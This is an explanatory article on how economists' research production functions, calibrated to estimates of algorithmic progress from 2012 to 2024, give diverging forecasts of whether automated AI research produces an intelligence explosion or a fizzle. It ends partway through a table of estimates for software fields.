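# Research production functions that fit past AI progress equally well and forecast different futures

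## Research production functions and the 2012–2024 record

A research production function is a formula that calculates the speed of technological progress from the amount of research effort and how advanced the technology already is. Economists developed these formulas to study the growth of whole economies, and the best-known version comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Researchers have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho recount in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Forecasters now use it to predict how AI will progress once AI systems do most of the research themselves. Several versions of the formula fit the progress of 2012–2024 about equally well but give very different forecasts, with some predicting that progress keeps accelerating and others that it speeds up for a while and then slows.

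### Software level, research labour and research compute

The software level, written A, measures how efficiently AI training uses computing power ("compute"). It is the inverse of the compute needed to train a system to a fixed capability, so if new algorithms and better training data halve that compute, A doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

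Improving AI systems takes both thinking and experiments. Research labour (L) is the thinking, whether humans or AI systems do it. Research compute (K) is the computing power used for experiments. It is separate from training compute, which is used to produce the finished system, and it is the larger of the two. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

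### The general law

Labour and compute together make up research effort (R), a single number. The general law is then:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant that sets the units. The parallel exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more effort is applied at once. It is normally below 1 because people working side by side partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%. The difficulty exponent β measures how much harder improvements get to find as the easy ones run out. With β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate from the same effort.

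A constant research effort produces slowing progress whenever β is positive, so steady growth in A needs growing effort. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort therefore equals λ/β. This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A forecaster can calculate r from the two average growth rates without knowing λ or β separately, so the estimate depends heavily on how those averages are measured.

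The labour weight α is the percentage by which research effort R rises when labour rises by 1% and compute stays fixed.

### When AI does the research

Until recently, humans supplied nearly all research labour, and it grew only as fast as companies could hire. Automated researchers run on chips, so if software improves until the same work takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Most models assume that research labour therefore rises in proportion to the software level, which creates a feedback loop in which better software adds researchers and they improve the software further.

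Putting that rule into the general law, with research compute fixed, makes research effort grow as A^α and leaves:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λα − β)

The outcome now depends on the sign of the exponent. If λα is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the result is an explosion. If λα is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises, and the result is a fizzle. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. Equivalently, the ratio λα/β, the labour-only returns, is above 1 for an explosion and below 1 for a fizzle.

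As an illustration, suppose the first doubling of A takes one year. With an exponent of +0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just under six years, and an infinite series of doublings takes less than eight. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must break down before then. With an exponent of −0.2, a fizzle, progress continues but keeps slowing. Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the thousandfold gain takes about twenty years.

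Authors define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and call a rising growth rate "self-sustaining acceleration". Their test, which also works when exponents aren't constant, is whether a 1% rise in A, through every channel at once, raises the absolute pace of improvement by more than 1%. This condition may hold at one level of A and fail at a higher one, producing a growth spurt that ends. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, excludes such spurts by requiring the growth rate to keep rising however large A becomes.

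The rule that labour follows A is rough. A measures how efficiently developers can train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can support depends on how efficiently those systems run. Tadepalli uses running efficiency for this reason. The rule also doesn't account for how good the researchers are. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, software raises AI capabilities, which then speed up research. They consider the effect of capabilities on research the hardest link in the loop to measure.

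One way to compare the formulas is to apply the same shock to each, suddenly multiplying research labour by 1,000 while holding compute fixed. If λα is 0.3, the growth rate of A jumps about eightfold. Growth after that depends on whether labour stays at its new level or keeps growing with A, and on the shape of the formula at levels of effort that nobody has yet observed.

### How fast software improved

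Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had to infer A from the published literature because nobody had tracked it over time. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they gathered more than 400 language models with scores on three standard bodies of text, drawing on around 200 papers and testing 25 models themselves. They had all the data they needed for 231 models from 2012 to 2023: publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), amount of training text, and error in predicting the next piece of text.

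They started from a scaling law, an equation in which prediction error falls smoothly as models and training sets grow. They then assumed that each year multiplies a model's effective size and the effective amount of its training text, each by a constant factor, so that a newer model performs as if it were larger than it is. They estimated the two factors by fitting the equation to the data, and used them to calculate how long algorithms take to improve by as much as a doubling of compute would. Their estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means A grew about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Later authors usually round this to three.

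Ho and colleagues tried around 90 variants of the equation. The ten that best predicted left-out models gave a similar median doubling time of 7.8 months, but with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Compounded over eleven years, the slow end of the main estimate multiplies A by about 600 and the fast end by nearly 700 million.

Earlier studies of image recognition had found a similar pace. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose 2022 method Ho and colleagues adapted, found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, halved about every nine months. Tadepalli gives their 95% interval as 4 to 25 months. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured progress more directly by re-implementing well-known image classifiers. They found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. This is a halving about every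 fifteen months, slower than Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate but well within their interval.

These figures are averages over many years. The language-model estimate also assumes a steady pace, since its equation allows A to grow only at a constant exponential rate. Ho and colleagues state that their method cannot give reliable results for short periods. They tested for a single change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and only the 2017 break made a pronounced difference. They concluded that the data gave no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warned that the test could easily miss a smaller one. The record therefore provides little more than an average growth rate with a wide margin of error, which many differently shaped curves can match.

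The slope is also in doubt because the method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho reports the criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and concedes that it could be devastating for his own paper. He also lists a later calculation with updated data, which keeps the central figure of three a year but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

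### Later estimates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated software progress from the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon lengthens because training compute grows and because software improves. To separate the two, they looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share their algorithms but differ in compute. Within these families, ten times the compute was associated with a horizon nearly three times as long. They used this relationship to calculate how much growth in effective compute the observed trend required, then subtracted the growth in actual compute and attributed the rest to software. This gave software progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval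 from 1.9 to 37. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes some of the gains from post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are thin evidence for the relationship between compute and horizon, on which the estimate depends.

In 2026 Ho revised his best guess, for all training including post-training, to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence shoddy and says the number might change from one day to the next. Part of the problem is that many estimates come from lines fitted to a handful of models. For example, he notes that Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released about a month apart and performed similarly, although GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, the pair implies that A grows by a factor of five every month. Fits of this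 kind can give high figures even after averaging. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute to date, and estimates a 60-fold annual rate.

The spread is partly a matter of definition. Ho thinks most of the recent gains came from better data, including text that stronger models generate for weaker ones to learn from. DistilBERT, an early model trained with the help of a stronger one, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold improvement in software if the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

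### Progress that depends on scale

A different objection concerns the meaning of A. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical gains experimentally. They took a small modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time to see how much extra compute each omission required. Multiplied together, the separate gains over the transformer's predecessor, the LSTM, should have come to about 22-fold, but the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances from the literature for changes they could not test, the total stayed below 100-fold, compared with the gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend.

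The two results can be reconciled if some innovations help more at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold. If that trend continues, the advantage reaches 352-fold at the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023, which is far less than the largest runs of that year used. Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between model size and training text, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and all the other innovations together multiply it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

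On this account, the growth of A depended a good deal on the growth of training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at about fourfold a year. The transformer was introduced in 2017, and its advantage over the LSTM kept widening as companies spent more on compute, even without further discoveries. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers shows efficiency rising by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Tadepalli converts the part that does not depend on scale into an annual rate and gets only about 9%.

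This matters for every formula in which A depends only on research effort and on its own level. If larger training runs delivered much of the past growth, such a formula attributes to research effort gains that would have stopped if compute had stopped growing. Ho draws this conclusion and considers an explosion less likely because of it, although his faster estimate of progress is a reason to consider one more likely. The evidence is inconclusive because the experiments used tiny models. Extrapolating from them to the scale of 2023 spans a factor of about 100,000, so a small error in the measured slopes changes the total a great deal. Ho also notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

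| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models before post-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same, at the compute of typical notable models, relative to LSTMs | 2.1× | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, with some post-training, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
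| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

### What is known about research effort

Researchers estimate the other half of the calculation, the growth of research effort, using proxies such as the number of published papers in a field. This count omits research that companies don't publish and ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique from image recognition, but a count of language papers excludes the work that produced it. Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty in other fields. A team of economists gave up on studying the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and it was unclear which research to count.

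Staff numbers are the other common measure of research input. OpenAI's headcount has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to figures Tadepalli collects, while research and engineering staff across the sector grew by about 23% a year. Both are defensible measures of research labour, but they imply returns to research that differ by a factor of four. Erdil and colleagues explain that in a young field, a narrow group starts from almost nothing and so grows much faster than the broad community whose ideas it uses. Company headcounts also include sales and legal staff, and they cover only the last few years, whereas the best-known estimate of A goes back to 2012.

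Compute is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a November 2026 estimate that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but that spending includes serving customers as well as research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on compute to run AI systems as researchers. They quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, so this input may be changing faster than any other.

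Erdil and colleagues report that the data are often not good enough to choose a measure of effort by testing which candidate best explains the growth of A. Frequently, no measure fits significantly better than a law with λ set to zero, in which research has no effect on progress.

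## Why one record fits many formulas

Several formulas would fit the past record even if forecasters knew software, labour and compute exactly for every year, provided that all three grew together at a steady rate. A made-up record with round numbers and no measurement error shows why. In it, the software level A triples every year for 12 years, a total gain of about 530,000-fold. Research labour L and research compute K each grow by 58% a year, or about 240-fold in total.

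The exponents come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote for the research organisation Forethought. The paper simulates software progress after AI has taken over all AI research. Its median estimates and the made-up record give the formulas a shared calibration, so they can be compared.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
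|---|---|---|
| Growth of A | 3× a year for 12 years | Illustration |
| Growth of labour and of compute | 58% a year each | Chosen to match the exponents |
| Parallel exponent, λ | 0.6 | Forethought's assumption |
| Labour weight, α | 0.5 | Forethought's assumption |
| Labour-only returns, λα/β | 1.2 | Forethought's estimate |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.25 | Follows from the three rows above |
| Returns to research, λ/β | 2.4 | Follows from λ and β |

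The estimate of 1.2 starts from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8 because better software also makes AI researchers more capable, and raise it to 4 to include post-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be designing algorithms for ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements should be harder to find by 2030. Most of these steps are judgement calls, and the simulations use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

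They also measure software in a different unit from A. They count a doubling whenever an improvement is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers, and assume that software measured this way recently doubled every three months. The choice of unit affects the exponents. If each doubling of A counted as two doublings of software, β would halve and the returns to research would double. Similarly, Tadepalli notes that the technology level in his own model has no natural units and that the data can identify only certain combinations of exponents.

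The made-up record applies Forethought's exponents to a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, and the 58% is the growth in inputs that makes the numbers agree. Leading laboratories have expanded faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and A both triple each year, which gives returns to research of 1 instead of 2.4. With α at 0.5, labour-only returns would then be 0.5, well below the threshold for explosive growth. The shared calibration is just above that threshold, so it is useful for comparing formulas but shouldn't be read as the most likely case.

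### Steady growth reveals only the ratio of the exponents

Suppose A and research effort R grow at constant continuous rates g_A and g_R. The general law allows this steady growth only if λ × g_R = β × g_A, which makes R^λ and A^(−β) cancel out. In units where A and R both start at 1, the law then reduces to g_A = θ. Every pair of exponents with the ratio λ/β = g_A/g_R therefore fits perfectly.

In the made-up record, g_A is ln 3 (about 1.10) and g_R is ln 1.58 (about 0.46), so their ratio is 2.4. The calibrated pair, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, has the same ratio and reproduces all 12 years exactly. So do λ = 0.3 with β = 0.125 and λ = 1 with β = 0.417. Measuring A weekly instead of yearly would not help tell these pairs apart, because every new point would lie on the same curve.

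For a given α, whether an explosion follows depends on the ratio, so the answer is the same for all these pairs, but the speed of the explosion differs. If labour suddenly rises a thousandfold, progress becomes 2.8 times as fast with λ = 0.3, 7.9 times as fast with λ = 0.6 and 32 times as fast with λ = 1.

The formula doesn't even have to be a power law. The general law is equivalent to growth = θ × z^λ, where z = R/A^(β/λ) compares research effort with the effort needed to keep up with rising difficulty. In steady growth z stays at 1, so any function of z that gives a growth rate of 1.10 at z = 1 fits the record. As effort rises, growth might increase without limit under one such function and never more than double under another. Choosing between them requires observations in which effort departs from its usual relationship with the software level.

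Real series have the same problem when their growth is nearly steady. Erdil and colleagues compared 67 years of US productivity with estimates of the number of researchers, and found a correlation of 0.974 between the logarithms of the two series. A correlation of c multiplies the effective sample size for estimating λ and β separately by 1 − c², which here leaves the equivalent of about three observations. Their best fit had λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8) and β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise describes λ for the whole economy as hard to separate from the diminishing returns to technological progress.

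For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of researchers, so they combined these with broad priors on the exponents. Their 90% intervals ran from 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.1 for β, each about a twentyfold range. The interval for the ratio ran from 0.82 to 2.4, about a threefold range. Forethought's simulations reflect this difference by drawing labour-only returns and λα independently, so that a higher λα implies a higher β. Davidson and Houlden justify this choice by saying that their best evidence concerns the ratio.

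Uneven inputs can make it possible to estimate the exponents separately. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a public record of how many tests its developers run each day, and this number has risen and fallen while the program improved. Using 255 measurements of its software level, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1, so λ/β is about 0.8. Dividing software's average growth by testing's would have given a ratio of 2.4.

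The chess result is also a reason for caution about the ratio, because dividing average growth rates works only if growth was steady. Suppose a forecaster knows only the first and last values of A in the made-up record. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 instead of 2.4, but the curve still passes through both points if θ is chosen to fit. Along this curve, A would rise 97-fold in the first year and slow to 1.8-fold a year by the end. Data would probably rule out a slowdown that large, but a milder one could easily go undetected.

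Forecasters of AI progress are in nearly the same position, because they too have little more than an average growth rate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the evidence for constant progress quite weak. They suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

### Equal growth hides how labour and compute combine

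The argument so far treats research effort as a single number. Combining labour and compute into that number requires another formula, and economists commonly use the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

R = (α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits effort, so extra researchers eventually add nothing without more compute. When σ is above 1, either input can keep raising effort on its own. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^α × K^(1−α), in which each 1% rise in labour adds α% to effort.

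If labour and compute grow in proportion, each equals the same number n when measured relative to its starting level. The terms inside the brackets then add up to n^ρ, because α and 1 − α sum to 1, and raising n^ρ to the power 1/ρ gives n. Research effort is therefore n for every value of σ. After 12 years of the made-up record, effort has risen about 240-fold, whether compute and labour are perfect substitutes or useless without each other.

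The same holds for any formula with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume constant returns in their CES function, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this assumption does not restrict the model. Research effort is an abstract index, so if doubling both inputs quadrupled it, one could use its square root instead and double λ without changing the predicted growth of software.

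The labour weight α also disappears from the calculation, although it determines whether an explosion happens. With returns to research of 2.4, labour-only returns exceed 1 if α is above 0.42. Forecasters can't tell from a record of proportional growth whether α is above that threshold, so they have to estimate it another way. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, labour's share of spending equals α. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. At the same returns to research, that share gives labour-only returns of 0.8 and a fizzle, whereas Forethought's assumption of one half gives 1.2 and an explosion.

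The choice of σ makes a large difference when labour is multiplied by 1,000 and compute stays fixed. Research effort doubles if σ is 0.5, rises 32-fold with the Cobb-Douglas function, and rises 266-fold if σ is 2.

Labour and compute did not actually grow in proportion. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, much faster than its staff. Different values of σ therefore give somewhat different histories of research effort. These differences could help to identify σ, but the estimate is sensitive to modelling choices. From one set of laboratory data, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 or at roughly zero, depending on how they modelled the need for compute.

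### A distant ceiling leaves no trace

Algorithms can't improve forever, and a simple way to include a limit is to multiply growth by a term that shrinks to zero as A approaches a maximum, Amax:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β) × (1 − A/Amax)

At any moment, the extra term lowers growth by the fraction A/Amax. When A is a millionth of the maximum, growth is 0.0001% lower than it would be without a ceiling.

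These small losses hardly accumulate. A grows exponentially, so nearly all of the loss occurs in the last few years, when A is closest to the ceiling. Over the whole record, the losses lower the natural logarithm of A by about (A_end − A_start)/Amax. If the ceiling is 100 times the final software level, A ends about 1% lower than it would without a ceiling. If the ceiling is only ten times that level, A ends about 9% lower, which is roughly one month of progress when A triples each year. No existing method could detect a one-month difference over 12 years. The record therefore provides almost no evidence against a ceiling just one order of magnitude away, even though such a ceiling would end any explosion quickly.

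Estimates of the ceiling have to come from other arguments. Forethought places it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software level at which AI first automates AI research, with a median of 11. At the median, the ceiling term would lower growth by one part in 100 billion. Davidson and Houlden reached the range by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how far human learning could be improved. They call it a massive remaining uncertainty.

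### Returns that decline slowly leave a faint bend

In Forethought's simulations, by contrast, each doubling of software subtracts the same amount from the returns to research, until they reach zero at the limit. The limit therefore slows progress from the beginning, because returns depend on how many doublings remain rather than on the absolute gap between A and its maximum.

The made-up record illustrates how much this would have changed past growth. Suppose the limit lies 11 orders of magnitude above the final value of A. A rose by 5.7 orders of magnitude over the record, so it started 16.7 orders of magnitude below the limit, and returns were then about 1.5 times as high as at the end. If effort grows by 58% a year and the growth of A is proportional to returns, A grows 3.8-fold a year at first and 2.4-fold a year by the end.

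A curve with this slowdown can start and finish at the same points as steady tripling, but it runs higher in between because more of the progress comes early. The gap is widest near the middle of the period. After six years, A has risen about 1,450-fold, roughly twice the 729-fold rise under steady tripling. Moving the limit changes this ratio only moderately, to 3 if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away and 1.7 if it is 16.

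A bend of this size is small compared with the measurement error. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the average pace, 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, contains both the initial and the final speed. Detecting the bend would also require separate estimates for early and late years, which are much less precise. When Ho and colleagues dropped all transformers from their data, removing nearly half of the models, they estimated that compute requirements halved every 8.8 months, but the interval, −30.6 to 34.8 months, was too wide to show whether software had improved at all. Their estimate of the gain from the transformer is also imprecise, at 7.2-fold with an interval of 3.3 to 46.

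Their test for a change of pace gives slight evidence against a slowdown, since the median estimate of the pace was faster after every dividing year they tried than before it. Steadily falling returns would have slowed progress if effort had grown at a constant rate, but faster growth in effort could have offset them.

The choice of statistical equation for measuring A leaves further room for different formulas. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which progress changes how much a model benefits from greater size and more data, instead of multiplying both by a constant factor each year. Their preferred equation explained about 91% of the variation in models left out of the fit, and the alternatives explained 88% to 91%.

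The straight-line decline in returns is a guess. Davidson and Houlden say it could be "very wrong in either direction". Returns might collapse long before software reaches the limit, perhaps because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold steady until the last order of magnitude. A late collapse would bend the past record even less than the straight-line decline does.

### The thousandfold increase

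Comparing the formulas requires a test that goes beyond past conditions. At time zero, the end of the 12-year record, research labour jumps from L0 to 1,000 × L0. Research compute stops growing and stays at K0, and no human researchers join later. The software level starts at A0, its value at time zero. The test has two versions.

With fixed labour, the jump happens once and nothing follows it:

L = 1,000 × L0

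With growing labour, the larger workforce then keeps expanding in proportion to A:

L = 1,000 × L0 × A/A0

The fixed-labour and growing-labour versions produce the same immediate acceleration, about eightfold in the calibrated Cobb-Douglas case. With fixed labour, growth then slows again, so this version measures how long a single boost lasts. Only the version with growing labour contains the feedback loop that could cause an explosion.

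The size of the jump follows Forethought's definition of full automation, in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast. That multiplies labour by 900, which the test rounds to 1,000. Forethought's simple economic model applies the parallel exponent, λ, only to the increase in the number of researchers, because having more of them leads to duplicated work. That increase speeds up progress 2.8-fold and faster thinking speeds it up 5.5-fold, for a combined effect of about 15-fold. The thousandfold test applies λ to the whole increase in labour. The resulting eightfold acceleration happens to match the median that Davidson and Houlden use in their simulations, which they chose after also considering surveys of AI researchers. Their range runs from 2-fold to 32-fold.

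A real transition would be more gradual. Davidson and Houlden point out that weaker AI systems would have found some of the easier improvements before full automation, leaving fewer for later systems to find. Compute would probably also keep growing. The test excludes both effects so that any difference in the results comes from the formulas.

The test also applies every formula far outside the range of the record. In the made-up history, labour per unit of compute never changes, but the test multiplies it by 1,000 in an instant, and it keeps rising in the version with growing labour. Ho and Whitfill raise this concern about the general law itself. Economists designed that law for economies whose inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and Ho and Whitfill would not be surprised if it proved badly wrong for inputs that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

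## A constant exponent

The simplest way to forecast with the general law is to assume that its exponents never change. Each doubling of the software level then makes the next doubling harder by the same factor. Jones proposed this form of the law in 1995, and most forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on it.

### Why economists adopted it

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. Ideas never get harder to find in that model, so twice as many researchers make technology advance twice as fast. US history contradicts this. In the data that Erdil and colleagues reanalysed, research inputs grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, almost thirtyfold in total, but productivity growth averaged only 1.41% a year and did not speed up thirtyfold.

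A positive β removes the contradiction, because rising difficulty can then fully offset rising effort. Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that many rival growth models do not easily explain why growth stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose exponentially.

Estimates of the returns to research are low for the US economy. Dividing the two growth rates gives 0.27, Erdil and colleagues' statistical fit gives 0.25, and a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists gives 0.32. Bloom's team assumed that λ was 1, which puts β at about 3.1, so each doubling of productivity makes further proportional gains more than eight times as hard. Forecasters of AI want to know whether the returns are several times higher for software.

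### Difficulty against labour

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing. Progress is steady when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many, as in the accelerating case, an infinite number of doublings takes eight months in total.

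In the Jones law, each doubling of A makes the next one harder by a factor of 2^β but speeds up research by a factor of 2^(λα). When labour-only returns are above 1, each doubling therefore takes less time than the last.

On the shared calibration (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), each doubling makes the next one 19% harder and research 23% faster, so the next doubling takes 3.4% less time. Labour-only returns of 1.2 therefore produce only a slight acceleration, even though they are above the threshold.

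Published discussions usually put the threshold at λ/β = 1 instead. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, for example, assumes that research effort is proportional to the number of AI researchers, which amounts to setting α to 1. If α is 0.5, fixed compute holds research back, and λ/β has to exceed 2 for an explosion. An estimate of 1.4 therefore implies an explosion if α is 1 and a fizzle if α is 0.5.

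Both thresholds apply only while compute stays fixed. Erdil and colleagues also model an economy that reinvests its output in capital, which then serves as the input to research. Growth in that model explodes if the sum of the returns to research and capital's weight in production exceeds 1, so returns well below 1 can be enough. Even if progress in software alone fizzled, software and hardware together could still drive an explosion.

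### The thousandfold increase

On the shared calibration, the thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 7.9-fold, so the doubling time of A falls from 7.6 months to 29 days.

If labour then stays at its new level, nothing offsets the rising difficulty:

pace relative to the old pace = 1,000^0.3 × (A/A0)^(−0.25)

This returns to 1 when A has risen by a factor of 1,000^(0.3/0.25) = 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000. The exponent 1.2 is the labour-only returns, which therefore measure how much software improves after a single boost to labour, with labour fixed afterwards, before progress slows to its old pace. The gain takes 3.2 years, compared with 7.5 at the old pace. After that, progress is slower than before the jump. A company that never received the extra researchers but kept expanding labour and compute by 58% a year would catch up after about 12 years.

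If labour grows with A, the extra researchers slightly more than offset the difficulty, and the pace rises in proportion to A^0.05. The time needed to multiply the software level by a factor m is then:

t = (1 − m^(−0.05)) / 0.436 years

For a thousandfold gain, the formula gives 0.67 years, or eight months. As m approaches infinity, m^(−0.05) shrinks to zero and t approaches 2.3 years. The software level would therefore rise about 95,000-fold in the first year and by more than 17 orders of magnitude in total by the end of the second, then become infinite about three and a half months after that.

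The jump accounts for nearly all of the early speed. By the time software has improved a thousandfold, the feedback loop has made progress only 41% faster than it was just after the jump. If the pace had stayed constant after the jump, the same gain would have taken nine and a half months instead of eight.

Labour-only returns of 0.9 produce a fizzle. Raising β from 0.25 to 0.33, with λ and α unchanged, is one way to get them. The initial jump is again 7.9-fold, but each doubling takes 2.3% longer than the last. The made-up record still fits if labour and compute grew by 84% a year instead of 58%. The growth rate that separates the two outcomes is 73%, so a moderate error in measuring past inputs can reverse the forecast.

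| Gain in software since the jump | Labour fixed, returns 1.2 | Labour grows, returns 0.9 | Labour grows, returns 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Thousandfold | 2.1 years | 11 months | 8 months |
| Millionfold | 14 years | 2.0 years | 14 months |
| Billionfold | 81 years | 3.4 years | 18 months |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 2.3 years |

"Fizzle" is a misleading name for the middle case. Software improves a thousandfold in less than a year, and progress would not fall back to its old pace for 24 years. By then software would have improved by 27 orders of magnitude, which no real technology is likely to allow. The time needed for the first thousandfold gain differs by less than three months between the two sides of the threshold.

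Eth and Davidson reach a similar conclusion with other numbers. If the first doubling takes a month and returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They consider this roughly as fast as recent frontier AI progress, including gains from better and more plentiful hardware. With returns of 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last. Their calculation sets λ to 1, which ignores the duplication of parallel work and so exaggerates the difference between high and low returns.

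### Equal returns, unequal speeds

Every pair of exponents with the calibrated ratio of 2.4 fits the past record. Each also predicts that a one-off boost wears off after a gain of about 4,000-fold, because that figure depends only on λα/β. But the pairs predict very different timetables for an explosion.

| λ | β | Immediate jump in pace | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
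| 0.3 | 0.125 | 2.8-fold | 2.0 years | 13 years |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 7.9-fold | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 22-fold | 80 days | 6.5 months |

Direct estimates of λ do little to narrow this range. For four fields of software, Erdil and colleagues obtained central values between 1.3 and 2.1, with intervals that run from well below 1 to 5 or more. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them partly to a lack of data, but hope the ratio is still about right. The central value for image recognition, 1.4, would turn the thousandfold increase into a 130-fold jump.

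### Estimates from counts of authors and papers

Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a public database of academic work, to measure research effort in four fields of software. For image recognition, they counted everyone who had published a paper that the database labels as both computer vision and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers).

Existing studies gave only an average rate of software progress for each field, so Erdil and colleagues relied on broad priors, the values they thought plausible before seeing the data. They assigned a 90% probability to λ/β being between 0.03 and 37, and even a single growth rate narrowed that range considerably.

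Besides image recognition, they covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) and linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints). The author doubling times below follow from their figures.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Number of authors doubled every | Returns, λ/β | 90% interval |
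|---|---|---|---|---|
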